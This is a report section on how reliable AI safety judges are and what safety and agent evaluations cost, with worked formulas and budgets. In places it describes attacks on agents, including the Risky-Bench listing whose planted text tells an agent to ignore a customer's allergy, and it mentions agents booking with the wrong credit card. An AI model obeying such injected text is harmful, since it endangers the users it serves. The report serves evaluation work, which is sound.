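Developers usually check a judge on ordinary answers, and its accuracy can fall sharply on other kinds. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tests four judges, including Llama Guard 3 and HarmBench's own classifier, on answers that attackers had extracted from four open-weight models. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges did little better than chance.

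This alarming result comes from an unusually hard sample. The researchers had people label only answers that another automatic judge had flagged as harmful, and people found 5,205 of those 6,642 answers harmless. The sample therefore left out the plain refusals that any judge would get right. The result shows that people need to check answers flagged as harmful when a model has been attacked, but it does not show that half the labels in a normal test are wrong.

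Using several judges helps only partly. In the same study, judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously on the wrong label for an answer, presumably because they share the same weaknesses. Keeping only the 41 requests that judges labelled most accurately raised average accuracy to 70%. This makes the score more dependable, but the benchmark no longer tests for some of the subtler harms.

Language-model judges are also less reliable on advice, which matters more to a council than jailbreaks do. Vishnubhotla and colleagues gave six judges the same answers and asked whether each answer was safe. For violence and crime, the judges agreed 92% of the time in English. For regulated advice and automated decisions, they agreed 74% of the time, slightly less than expected by chance. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give it at all, while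 the other judges passed most of it. The study had no human labels, so it cannot show which judge was right. The evaluator has to define "safe advice" in the judge's instructions, or each judge will use its own definition.

Agreement between judges must be corrected for chance because most answers in a safety test are usually safe. Suppose two judges each flag three answers out of 100 as unsafe, but never the same ones. They agree on 94% of the answers, even though they disagree on every answer that either of them flagged.

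The language and style of answers also affect how reliably they can be labelled. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) reports a kappa between 0.81 and 0.84 for Hindi, Bengali and Marathi when the labels were just "safe" and "unsafe", and lower agreement on a graded scale. *IndicSafe*, which used four labels, reports a kappa of 0.64. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing only the style of the answers could raise the share of harmful answers that a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. A council that tests in Spanish should therefore check its judge on Spanish answers from its own chatbot.

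### Correcting a rate for judge error

Agreement alone is not enough to correct a score, because missed harms and false alarms push it in opposite directions. The correction needs two figures:

- Sensitivity (s) is the share of truly unsafe answers that the judge flags.
- Specificity (c) is the share of truly safe answers that the judge passes.

If the true unsafe rate is p, the judge flags a share s of the unsafe answers and a share 1 − c of the safe ones. The observed rate q is therefore:

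q = s × p + (1 − c) × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (q + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this formula for language-model judges. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test.

A judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 might flag 8% of a model's answers as unsafe. The formula then gives an estimated true unsafe rate of (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.85, or about 3.5%. In a run of 1,000 answers, about 35 would be unsafe, and the judge would flag about 32 of them. It would also flag about 48 of the 965 safe answers, so most of its 80 flags would be false alarms even though it classifies about 95% of all answers correctly.

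If the judge flags 4% of answers, the formula gives a rate of −1.2%, which is impossible. This judge should flag about 5% of answers even if all of them are safe, so a raw score of 4% cannot be distinguished from a true rate of zero. With this judge, the raw score is too high when the true rate is below 33% and too low when the true rate is above 33%.

A judge can have good overall agreement with people and still raise many false alarms. In *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on models that process audio, people checked 500 of the judge's labels and agreed with 90.8%. The judge missed only three of 186 unsafe answers but flagged 43 of 314 safe ones. At that rate, it would label about 14% of a perfectly safe model's answers unsafe.

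#### How many answers people need to label

To estimate sensitivity and specificity, people label a sample of answers and compare their labels with the judge's. The sample must include answers the judge passed as well as answers it flagged, or there is no way to estimate how many unsafe answers it misses.

A small human-labelled sample leaves the true rate very uncertain. Suppose people label 100 safe and 100 unsafe answers and find the figures used above, 0.95 and 0.90. If 8% of a run of 1,000 answers are flagged, the interval formula of Lee and colleagues gives a range for the true rate of zero to about 8%. Labelling 400 safe and 50 unsafe answers instead narrows the range to between 0.2% and 7%.

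When harm is rare, the extra labels on safe answers help most because nearly all the uncertainty comes from false alarms. Lee and colleagues suggest first labelling about ten answers of each kind, then using the results to decide how to divide the remaining labels.

#### When the correction fails

The denominator, s + c − 1, measures how much better the judge is than guessing. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when this number is small. The number is zero for a judge that does no better than chance, and no formula can then correct the score.

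An institution also cannot assume that a judge's error rates carry over from one system to another. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) tests whether AI agents behave less safely after they build up a memory of earlier tasks. A human annotator checked the same judge on 855 answers without memory and 855 with it:

| | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Specificity | 0.95 | 0.83 |
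| Unsafe according to the judge | 13.3% | 33.6% |
| Unsafe according to the annotator | 9.7% | 20.7% |

Memory made the agents less safe, but the judge's errors made the effect look nearly twice as large as it was. Correcting the second result with the error rates from the first would hardly help, since it would give 32% instead of 20.7%. Somebody should label a new sample whenever the target model or its set-up changes.

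Published error rates need care too. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports a false positive rate of 3.7% for its judge, calculated by dividing ten false alarms by all 270 answers, safe and unsafe. The paper's other figures imply that only about 75 answers were safe, so the judge's specificity was nearer 0.87 than the 0.96 the reported rate suggests. Working from the raw counts is safer, if the paper gives them.

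### Adding up the labels

Most benchmarks report the share of answers that passed, or the share that failed. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* found that 166 of 210 benchmarks use this as their main or only measure. Such a score is easy to understand, but it counts an insult the same as working instructions for a weapon. Only 36 of the benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those justify their levels. A severity scale with no stated basis is hard to defend in an audit, so an institution may do better to report a separate pass rate for each kind of harm.

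If the harness puts each item to the model several times, the developer must decide how many failed answers make the item a failure. Jailbreak tests often count an attack as successful if the judge flags any one answer, which also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If the judge has a specificity of 0.95, it wrongly flags 5% of safe answers. A model that gives 20 safe answers to an item then has a 64% chance of at least one false flag, if the errors are independent. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack that makes up to 10,000 attempts per request looked like the most successful in one comparison, but was the least successful after correction for false flags.

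Small technical decisions can also change a score. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) used a language model as a judge to compare 6,920 answers with summaries of the unsafe answer the researchers expected. The judge returned no label for 5% of the answers, and the researchers counted those as not matching. Because they disclosed this, readers can work out that the true share of matches could be up to five points higher.

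#### Unclear answers from small models

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, published in August 2026, examines what happens when a judge often cannot decide. The researchers tested 26 open-weight models with 124 million to 4 billion parameters. Organisations use such models when money is short or private data must stay on their own machines.

One study ran five benchmarks, including HarmBench, AIR-Bench and BBQ, for a total of 741,312 evaluations. GPT-4o judged three of the five. A harmful answer scored 0, an unclear answer 0.5 and a safe refusal 1. Unclear answers were very common. On HarmBench, 92% of one model's answers were unclear, so its average score of 0.51 contained almost no information about safety.

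Two models on AIR-Bench show how much depends on the treatment of these answers. GPT-2 Small dates from 2019 and often cannot follow a complicated request. Llama 3.2 3B is a much more capable model from 2024. The paper's figures give these scores, where higher is safer:

| Treatment of unclear answers | GPT-2 Small | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Count as half safe (the usual rule) | 0.59 | 0.53 |
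| Count as harmful | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Count as safe | 0.93 | 0.57 |
| Leave out | 0.77 | 0.54 |

The older model looks safer under the usual rule, probably because it was too weak to produce anything recognisably harmful. It gave unclear answers 69% of the time, against 7% for Llama, and clear refusals only half as often as Llama.

The researchers also compared GPT-4o with a second judge, Llama 3.1 405B, on 16 of the models. The two judges gave identical labels to 75% of HarmBench answers and opposite labels to only 4%. The remaining disagreements concerned unclear answers. With GPT-4o's labels, a model's rank on HarmBench moved by an average of 7.4 places depending on how the researchers counted unclear answers. On Simple Safety Tests, a set of 100 short and obviously unsafe prompts, it moved by less than one place.

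The paper concludes that these benchmarks alone are not enough to support decisions about small models when unclear answers are common. It proposes multiplying the average score by the share of clear answers, which would give GPT-2 Small a score of 0.18 and Llama 0.49. The size of that penalty is arbitrary, and reporting the harmful, safe and unclear shares separately is more informative. The study used no human labels, so it shows that the rankings are unstable but not which ranking is right. The problem is much smaller for models with 7 billion parameters or more.

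#### Identical names for different measures

Even a carefully calculated score can mislead a reader who assumes that its name has a standard meaning. Solanke, whose April 2026 catalogue is a single-author preprint, recorded how each benchmark defines its measures. Many share a name but measure different things:

- "Safety score" means keeping forbidden information secret in the benchmark NESSiE. In CASTLE, which is about students, it is an equally weighted average of several aspects of personal safety. In MedSafetyBench it is a weighted score for medical safety.
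- "Refusal rate" is good when high in SafetyPrompts, where the requests are harmful. OR-Bench's "over-refusal rate" is good when low, because its requests are harmless.

A supplier could quote a "safety score" of 90% from any of the first three, and a buyer would have to read both definitions before comparing it with a rival's 85%. Solanke gives examples of this problem but does not count how often it occurs, so its extent is uncertain.

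The catalogue also lists 137 of the 195 benchmarks as having stale code repositories. Old code may still work, but an institution that chooses one of these benchmarks will probably have to fix some problems itself.

### A checklist for choosing a benchmark

The institution can answer most of these questions in a few minutes from the paper and its code. For the rest, it can ask the developers or run a small trial.

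1. Does the paper state which risks the benchmark covers and which it leaves out? Read about 20 items and compare them with the institution's own list of risks.
2. Are the items public, and how old are they? The target model may have seen them in training.
3. Does the paper give the exact prompt, the temperature, the length limit and the number of attempts per item?
4. Which judge did the developers use, in which version and with what instructions? Can the institution still get access to it?
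5. How many of the judge's labels did people check, and did those answers come from similar models, in the right language and on the right subject? Look for the counts of missed harms and false alarms as well as the overall agreement.
6. What exactly counts as a failure, and does a high score mean safer or less safe?
7. What happens to unclear answers, blank labels and repeated attempts?
8. Would a model that refused every request, or produced nonsense, get a good score? If so, add a test of ordinary usefulness.
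9. Does the paper give a margin of error, and is it smaller than the difference that matters to the decision?
10. When did somebody last update the code, and does it run on a sample of ten items?

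## What a question-and-answer test costs

In a small question-and-answer test, staff time costs far more than using the models. At autumn 2026 prices, a council could put 1,200 questions to a commercial model and have a language model judge the answers for about $11. Paying staff to check 300 of those answers would cost about $750.

### The cost formula

The full cost of a test is:

C = N × r × (A + J) + w × (H + S)

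- N is the number of items, and r is the number of trials per item.
- A is the cost of one answer: input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price. Suppliers charge separately for the text a model reads and the text it writes, and usually charge several times more for the second.
- J is the cost of judging one answer with a language model, calculated in the same way. With a keyword rule or a multiple-choice answer key, J is practically zero.
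- H is the number of hours people spend checking the judge's labels, S is the number of hours they spend on set-up, and w is what an hour of their time costs.

Suppliers quote prices per million tokens, so A and J have to be divided by 1,000,000.

### The council's budget

Anthropic's price page, *Claude Sonnet 5.5*, lists the mid-range model, released on 28 September 2026, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Journal du Net's *Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5* gave the same prices in November. Prices change often, so a budget should use the current ones.

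Suppose the council's test has 1,200 items, 200 written by staff about local rules and 1,000 taken from public benchmarks. Each question is 150 tokens long, including brief instructions, and each answer is 600, so one answer costs $0.0063. For each item, the judge reads 1,000 tokens, enough for the question, the answer, a note of the right answer and its own instructions. It then writes 100 tokens, which brings the cost of judging one answer to $0.0030.

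| Cost | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 1,200 × $0.0063 | $7.56 |
| Judge | 1,200 × $0.0030 | $3.60 |
| Checking labels by hand | 300 answers × 3 minutes = 15 hours at $50 | $750.00 |
| Writing local questions | 200 questions × 6 minutes = 20 hours at $50 | $1,000.00 |
| Connecting the harness and doing a trial run | 16 hours at $50 | $800.00 |
| Total | | $2,561.16 |

The staff hours are assumptions, and a council that has never run a harness could easily need more. Tokens make up 0.4% of this budget, and would still make up less than 1% if all the staff work took half as long. Checking one answer by hand costs $2.50, about as much as having a model answer 270 items and a judge label them.

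The budget leaves out the cost of the extra text an application sends to its model with each question. The council's chatbot adds the supplier's instructions and passages from the documents it searches. If these add 5,000 tokens per question, the bill rises by $12. The council may never see this charge if its supplier bills a flat fee, but it should ask whether test questions count towards a usage limit.

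Rules about where data may go can also raise the price slightly. Anthropic's August price list, *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), includes a 10% surcharge for processing only in the United States. For Sonnet 5, the model before Sonnet 5.5, the surcharge was 20% on the part of Amazon's cloud reserved for US government work. A 20% surcharge adds about $2 to an $11 bill.

### More trials, languages and products

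The council may want several trials per item, especially with Sonnet 5.5, because its interface rejects any change to the default temperature.

The council may also want to test in Spanish and to compare three rival products. The next table shows how these choices affect the token bill and the labour that depends on the number of languages and products. It assumes that staff check 300 answers for each product in each language, since a judge's error rates may differ across products and languages. It also assumes that a bilingual colleague spends one minute checking each translated item, or 20 hours in all. The second column uses the answer length from the council's budget, and the third allows for a model that reasons before it answers.

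| Test | Tokens, 600 output per item | Tokens, 5,000 output per item | Checking and translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One product, English, one trial | $11 | $64 | $750 |
| Five trials per item | $56 | $320 | $750 |
| English and Spanish | $22 | $128 | $2,500 |
| Three products | $33 | $192 | $2,250 |
| All of these together | $335 | $1,919 | $5,500 |

Extra trials cost little because they add only tokens. Extra languages and products add people's time, and the full combination would exceed the council's budget of a few thousand dollars even without the cost of writing questions. The council could compare all three products in English and test only the best one in Spanish. Checking and translation would then cost $4,000, and writing questions and set-up would cost $1,800, for a labour total of $5,800, compared with $7,300 for the full combination.

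### How reasoning changes the bill

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and suppliers charge for it as output even when the user never sees it. If Sonnet 5.5 writes 5,000 tokens per item, including reasoning, the council's token bill rises from $11.16 to $63.96. Sonnet 5.5 reasons by default, at a high effort setting, so the council would have to change the settings to get the lower bill. The council should test with the setting its chatbot will use in service, since reasoning may affect the answers.

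A model's effort setting can affect the cost of a test more than its list price does. In *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, Willison (2026) asked Anthropic's cheapest model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. The drawing cost 0.09 cents at the lowest setting and 3.4 cents at the highest, about 36 times as much. Users cannot switch off this model's reasoning.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, saw the same effect on a larger scale in 2025. According to *Benchmarking Costs Climb*, OpenAI's o1 generated more than 44 million tokens on seven capability benchmarks, at a cost of $2,767. GPT-4o, which did not reason before answering, generated about 5.5 million and cost $109. o1 also cost about three times as much per output token, so the extra tokens explain only part of the gap. The company spent around $5,200 on 12 reasoning models and $2,400 on more than 80 others.

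These benchmarks included hard mathematics and programming problems, which require long reasoning. Refusing an obviously harmful request may take far less reasoning, so a safety test could cost less per item.

### Why list prices are a poor guide

The next table estimates what the test would cost with other models, using the council's token counts and assuming the judge is priced the same as the target model. The prices come from Willison and two Journal du Net comparisons.

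| Model | Price per million tokens, input / output | 600 output tokens per item | 5,000 output tokens per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.56 | $3.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 / $10 | $11.16 | $63.96 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $22.32 | $127.92 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $44.64 | $255.84 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $55.80 | $319.80 |

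Models with the same list price can cost different amounts to run. Journal du Net's *Anthropic vs OpenAI* compared three models from each company on four business tasks, such as extracting data from 20 invoices, and averaged three attempts. Costs differed by a factor of up to eight between competing models, although two of the three pairs had identical list prices.

Models with the same token prices can cost different amounts to test, partly because some reason at greater length. The Decoder's *Claude Sonnet 5 continues Anthropic's pattern of hiding price increases* reported that Sonnet 5 launched at its predecessor's token prices but cost about twice as much to use. Models also divide text into tokens differently. Willison found that a long prompt took about 1.25 times as many tokens in Haiku 5.5 as in Haiku 4.5.

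A model that uses fewer tokens can still cost more to test. *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 48 million tokens on one set of capability tests in late 2025, compared with 81 million for GPT-5.1. Opus cost $1,498 to test, and GPT-5.1 cost $859.

The council can avoid most of this uncertainty by first running 50 of its 1,200 items and multiplying the charge by 24. If the 50 are representative of the full set, this will give a better estimate than any price list.

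### From HELM to current prices

In 2022, Stanford researchers released HELM, a large collection of tests that covered bias, toxicity and disinformation as well as ordinary skills. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that testing each commercial model cost $85 to $10,926 in fees, while each open-weight model took 540 to 4,200 hours on a GPU, the kind of processor that runs AI models. Testing 30 models cost roughly $100,000 in total.

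The $85 paid for a partial run, in which a coding model answered about 60,000 queries. Most commercial models answered about 600,000, and the cheapest of those runs cost $168.

Tokens have since become much cheaper. Testing OpenAI's text-davinci-002 on 467 million tokens cost $9,337, or $20 per million. HELM's prompts were long and its answers short, so most of its tokens were input. At Sonnet 5.5's input price, 467 million tokens would cost $934, and at Haiku 5.5's they would cost $47.

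A model's reasoning can cancel the saving. If Sonnet 5.5 wrote 5,000 tokens for each of 600,000 queries, the output alone would cost $30,000, more than three times the 2022 bill for text-davinci-002.

### Published bills, and estimates for safety benchmarks

Itemised bills for current question-and-answer safety suites are hard to find. The closest published examples come from other fields.

*The Paradox of Robustness* (2026), a study of whether emotional content sways models' decisions, reports spending $5.35 on 16,564 calls to eight models, including $2.72 on Claude Haiku 4.5. Further experiments cost about $45, partly because the researchers used more expensive models and had to repeat calls when answers were in the wrong format. Institutions should therefore budget for retries and follow-up tests, which can cost several times as much as the main run.

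*MedHELM* (2025), a suite of 35 medical benchmarks, is at the expensive end. It estimates a cost of $805 to $1,806 per model, including the jury of language models that marked the answers, and about $11,739 to update the results for all nine models. These are upper bounds, calculated as if every answer reached its maximum length.

The formula can at least give the order of magnitude of a safety benchmark's cost. The estimates below use Sonnet 5.5's price and the council's token counts. For multiple-choice tests, they assume a five-token answer and no judge.

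| Benchmark | Items | Without reasoning | With 5,000 output tokens per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 510 | $5 | $27 |
| WMDP (multiple choice) | 3,668 | $1 | $185 |
| SOSBench | 3,000 | $28 | $160 |
| CySecBench | 12,662 | $118 | $675 |
| BBQ (multiple choice) | 58,492 | $20 | $2,942 |
| OR-Bench | About 80,000 | $744 | $4,264 |

Reasoning adds the most to the cost of multiple-choice tests, where a model may write thousands of tokens before choosing a letter. Few models are likely to reason for that long about one of BBQ's short scenes, so the $2,942 estimate is probably too high. An institution can also reduce the cost by running only some of the items.

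The hypothetical regulator could easily afford these tests. WMDP and SOSBench would cost about $1,700 together, even at GPT-6 Astra's price and with long reasoning. But the regulator couldn't settle the developer's claim with either benchmark. It would learn more about cyberattacks from agent tests, which can cost thousands of dollars per run.

### Hosted models and rented hardware

An institution can either pay a supplier per token, or rent GPUs by the hour and run an open-weight model itself. Hugging Face assumes $2.50 an hour for an H100, a widely used Nvidia GPU. *LongCapHarness* (2026) uses a price of $3.85 from the cloud company Nebius.

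Renting a GPU rarely makes sense for a test as small as the council's. At $3.85 an hour, the $11.16 token bill equals just under three hours of rental. To save money, the council would have to load the model, run every item and fix any faults within that time. An hour of staff time costs as much as 13 hours of GPU time, so an afternoon spent on technical problems would cost more than renting could save.

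Larger tests can be cheaper to run on rented hardware than through hosted models. *PlaylistEval* (2026), which compares language models as judges of video systems, reports the cost of hosted and local models for the same work. Seven hosted judges cost $245.39 in total, ranging from $4.32 to $82.21 each. Ten judges on the researchers' own GPUs cost $94.77 in total, at an assumed $4 an hour for the newer H200. Some hosted models were still cheaper than some local ones, as Gemma 4 26B, one of the larger local models, cost $15.50. None of these figures includes staff time.

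The model that judges the answers can need more GPU time than the model being tested. *GISTBench* (2026), which tests how well models work out a user's interests, used 162 H100 GPU-hours to evaluate a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters. A much larger Llama model, acting as judge, took 108 of those hours. At $3.85 per GPU-hour, the whole evaluation would cost about $624.

Hosting companies sell access to open-weight models by the token, so testing one does not require renting GPUs. In *The Paradox of Robustness*, 2,150 calls to a hosted Llama model with 8 billion parameters cost four cents. For most small institutions, this will be the cheapest way to test an open-weight model. Renting GPUs is more attractive when private data must stay under the institution's control, or when an auditor needs to repeat the test later on exactly the same model.

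### Fees for official tests

An institution may want a result from a recognised body rather than from a test it runs itself. MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, offers an official test called AILuminate. It covers 12 hazard categories and has 24,000 prompts per language. Half the prompts are public, for practice, and the rest are private, which makes it harder for developers to train a model on them.

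MLCommons does not publish a fee for the official test and asks interested organisations to fill in a form. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, it chose the systems of greatest public interest when it launched the first version, and offered sponsors the option of appearing in the public results.

MLCommons publishes its membership dues, though these are not a testing fee. Its *Get Involved* page lists $18,000 a year plus a one-time $18,000 for organisations with 10 to 499 staff. Larger organisations pay $90,000 a year plus a one-time $90,000. Academics, individuals and organisations with fewer than ten staff can join free, though some need the board's approval. The page announces an increase from June 2025, so current dues are probably higher. At the listed rate, a small council would pay $36,000 in its first year, about 14 times its whole testing budget. The council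 can join the working group behind AILuminate without becoming a member.

The practice test is much cheaper. MLCommons' *Technical Users* suggests using it until a system is ready, then submitting the system for the official test. At the council's token counts, answering all 12,000 practice prompts would cost about $76, or $604 with long reasoning, excluding the cost of judging the answers.

The official test would suit the council poorly even if it were free. MLCommons designed it for general-purpose chat systems, and it is not available in Spanish. MLCommons also counts a system as new after any change that affects how it works end to end, so the council would need another test if its supplier replaced the underlying model. The council can look up MLCommons' public results for the underlying model for free and spend its money on test questions about permits and waste collection.

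## What agent tests and expert studies cost

Model fees for testing one model as an agent usually range from tens of dollars to several thousand, compared with $11 for the council's 1,200 questions. Experts, secure computers and human volunteers can add far more than the fees, and published budgets often omit these expenses.

### Why agents use so many tokens

In a question-and-answer test, the model reads each item once. An agent works in steps. The model chooses an action, the scaffold carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing the next action. Because the model keeps no memory between calls, the scaffold usually resends the whole history at every step, and the supplier charges for all of it.

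If the opening instructions are P tokens long and each step adds k tokens to the history, a run of n steps uses this many input tokens:

n × P + k × n × (n − 1) / 2

The second part grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Suppose the instructions take 3,000 tokens and each step adds 1,000, of which the model writes 300 and its tools return 700. A 20-step run then uses 250,000 input tokens and 6,000 output tokens, which cost $0.56 at Sonnet 5.5's prices. One answer in the council's test cost about one-ninetieth as much. A 40-step run costs $1.92, more than three times as much as the 20-step run.

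Suppliers often discount text that the model has recently read, a practice called prompt caching. *SecProbe* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists a cached price of one tenth of the normal input price for GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model. If the same discount applied to every repeated token, the 20-step run would cost $0.15 instead of $0.56. However, *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) found that some calls missed the discount and that their share varied from run to run, so a budget that assumes the full saving may be too low.

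### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

The best public cost figures for agent tests come from *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), which compared many agents on the same software. Its 21,730 runs, each one attempt at one task, covered nine models and nine benchmarks. They cost about $40,000 in total, an average of about $1.84 per run.

These are capability tests in which agents browse websites, write programs, analyse scientific data and handle airline customers. The researchers left cybersecurity for later. The bill therefore indicates the cost of running agents, but not the cost of a safety evaluation.

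Costs also varied widely between benchmarks. Running one agent on the cheapest benchmark cost $13 on average, while the most expensive, a set of web-browsing tasks called Online Mind2Web, averaged over $450. The researchers did not run Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because they expected it to cost about $20,000, half as much as the entire project.

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) uses the leaderboard's records to update these figures. By then, 242 evaluations had cost about $46,000, an average of $190 for one agent on one benchmark. The median cost of testing one agent on all eight benchmarks in the study was roughly $800, or $100 per benchmark, so a few expensive agents account for much of the total.

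#### How the scaffold changes the bill

Running Online Mind2Web cost $171 with GPT-5 in one scaffold and $1,577 with Claude Sonnet 4 in another, but accuracy differed by only two percentage points. Both the model and the scaffold changed, so their effects can't be separated. Hugging Face cites a separate $22,000 study by the Exgentic project, in which the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold across agent set-ups.

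Spending more does not guarantee a better result. On GAIA, a benchmark that combines web research with reasoning, one agent cost $2,828 and got 28.5% of the answers right, while another cost $1,686 and got 57.6%. Kapoor and colleagues also found that more reasoning did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons.

A cheap scaffold can make a model look less capable than it is. Kapoor and colleagues compared a general-purpose scaffold with scaffolds written for particular benchmarks. The general one was cheaper in 20 of 24 comparisons, but the specialised ones did better in 11 of 12 on a programming benchmark and 9 of 12 on a benchmark about reproducing research. A council testing a finished product should use the product's own scaffold. A regulator checking a claim that a model cannot do something should try at least two scaffolds, including one written for the task.

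#### Why one run is rarely enough

An agent that makes an early mistake may never recover, so two attempts at the same task can end differently. Hugging Face cites a customer-service benchmark on which performance fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent had to succeed eight times in a row. According to the same article, repeating every run on the leaderboard eight times would raise the cost from $40,000 to about $320,000.

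How many repeats an institution needs depends on the claim. If a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of seeing at least one success in r attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^r

Three failed attempts are weak evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability. A model that completes an attack one time in ten has only a 27% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts. The chance is 65% with ten attempts and 96% with 30.

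#### Money lost to faults

Kapoor and colleagues paid for a full set of runs with an airline customer-service scaffold, then had to discard the results because the scaffold contained real examples from the benchmark. On three other benchmarks, agents met at least one obstacle in the test environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file, in roughly 40% of failed tasks. Some of those failures may not reflect the model's ability.

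A small trial run would catch many of these faults if somebody read the logs as well as the scores. Reading the logs can also reveal unsafe behaviour that a capability score misses, such as agents in this project booking flights with the wrong credit card.

The same researchers say that setting up a single benchmark could take one person a week, and that the free harness they built cuts this to hours. A team with no experience of agents should allow longer.

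### What safety tests have cost

#### Risky-Bench

*Risky-Bench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that order food, book local services and arrange travel. Each of the 750 tasks is an ordinary job with an attack hidden in it. In one, a customer who is allergic to mango wants a birthday cake, and a shop's listing contains planted text telling the agent to ignore the allergy. The same language model plays the customer and, in a separate call, judges the finished conversation. The seven agents broke the safety rule being tested in 25% to 60% of tasks.

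The researchers put the model fees for all seven agents at about $1,500. They estimate 100 million input tokens and 50 million output tokens per agent, and list the price of each model. Multiplying these out gives a different total:

| Model | Price per million tokens, input / output | Stated cost | Recalculated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | $0.50 / $3.00 | $250 | $200.00 |
| GPT-4.1 | $1.75 / $14.00 | $400 | $875.00 |
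| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $3.00 / $15.00 | $500 | $1,050.00 |
| Qwen-Plus | $0.40 / $1.20 | $100 | $100.00 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | $0.28 / $0.42 | $50 | $49.00 |
| Kimi K2 | $0.14 / $2.30 | $150 | $129.00 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | $0.11 / $0.29 | $50 | $25.50 |
| Total | | $1,500 | $2,428.50 |

For example, 100 × $0.50 plus 50 × $3.00 comes to $200 for Gemini. The gap in the totals comes from GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, whose stated costs are less than half the recalculated ones. The paper does not explain the difference, so the error could be in the prices, the token counts or the total.

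The token counts are rough. Each agent made about 1,000 runs averaging 20 turns, with an estimated 100,000 input tokens and 50,000 output tokens per run. The input estimate makes sense only if the agents dropped most of their output, such as their reasoning, from the history. Rereading all of it at each turn would have used far more input tokens.

Even so, the two totals are close enough for planning. They imply 21 to 35 cents a run, or a few hundred dollars to test a typical agent. Neither total separately lists the cost of the model that played the customer or the cost of the judge.

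People also spent about 45 hours labelling conversations. At the council's rate of $50 an hour, that would cost $2,250, nearly as much as the recalculated fees. The researchers report about 1,750 conversations, or about a minute and a half each. An auditor who has to defend the labels should budget more time per conversation.

#### SecProbe

SecProbe tests whether agents can find and repair security flaws in software. Each task is a small but complete project with planted flaws, and hidden tests check whether the agent's repair blocks attacks without breaking the program. The best agent fully repaired 28.33% of the projects.

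Luo and colleagues give a planning estimate of about $5,000, including a reserve, to run 353 tasks once with each combination of nine models and two scaffolds. That makes 6,354 runs at about 79 cents each, or roughly $280 for one model with one scaffold. Running each task five times would bring the total to about $25,000.

The test is most useful to an institution that wants to know whether an agent can make its software safer. For a regulator worried about attacks, it is indirect evidence, because an attacker must exploit flaws as well as find them.

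#### Security agents with a spending limit

Kassianik and colleagues gave each run a spending limit, usually $2.10. If the agent reached the limit, the harness stopped it and counted the task as failed. The attack test, Cybench, has 39 hacking challenges from professional competitions. The defence test has 31 questions about two simulated incidents, which the agent investigates by searching security logs. Every agent made three attempts at each task.

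| Model | Attack test: solved | Attack test: total cost | Defence test: points | Defence test: total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.1% | $42.47 | 81.0% | $56.42 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 86.4% | $48.88 | 73.0% | $43.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.2% | $94.58 | 93.9% | $28.80 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.4% | $1.55 | 91.4% | $44.29 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | $1.64 | 88.4% | $32.04 |

The bills for the 117 attack runs and 93 defence runs are small. They cover model fees and paid look-up services, but not servers, storage or the time analysts spent reviewing results.

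A limit also lets an institution calculate its largest possible bill in advance, by multiplying the number of tasks by the number of trials per task and the limit. For the attack test, that is 39 × 3 × $2.10, or about $246 per model.

But a spending limit can make a model look less capable than it is. Using an earlier run, the researchers recalculated attack success rates as if the limit had been $0.80. Claude Opus 4.8's rate fell from 74.4% to 55.6%, while GPT-5.5's fell by less than three percentage points because it had solved most challenges cheaply. A regulator should therefore raise the limit until the score stops rising, or state that the result holds only up to the limit used.

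The two lowest costs in the table, for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, reflect the models' safeguards, as do their low scores. Sol refused 106 of its 117 attack runs, and Fable refused all of its runs. After OpenAI verified the researchers' account, Sol solved 87.2% of the challenges. Kassianik and colleagues caution that other things may have changed between the two tests, but a tester who had stopped after the first would have badly underestimated the model. An institution that wants to measure capability should arrange verified access before paying for runs.

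### Tests that rent computers by the hour

Some agent tests require the agent to train AI models or repeat published research. These tests are relevant to the risk that AI systems will automate AI research, and they need GPUs as well as tokens.

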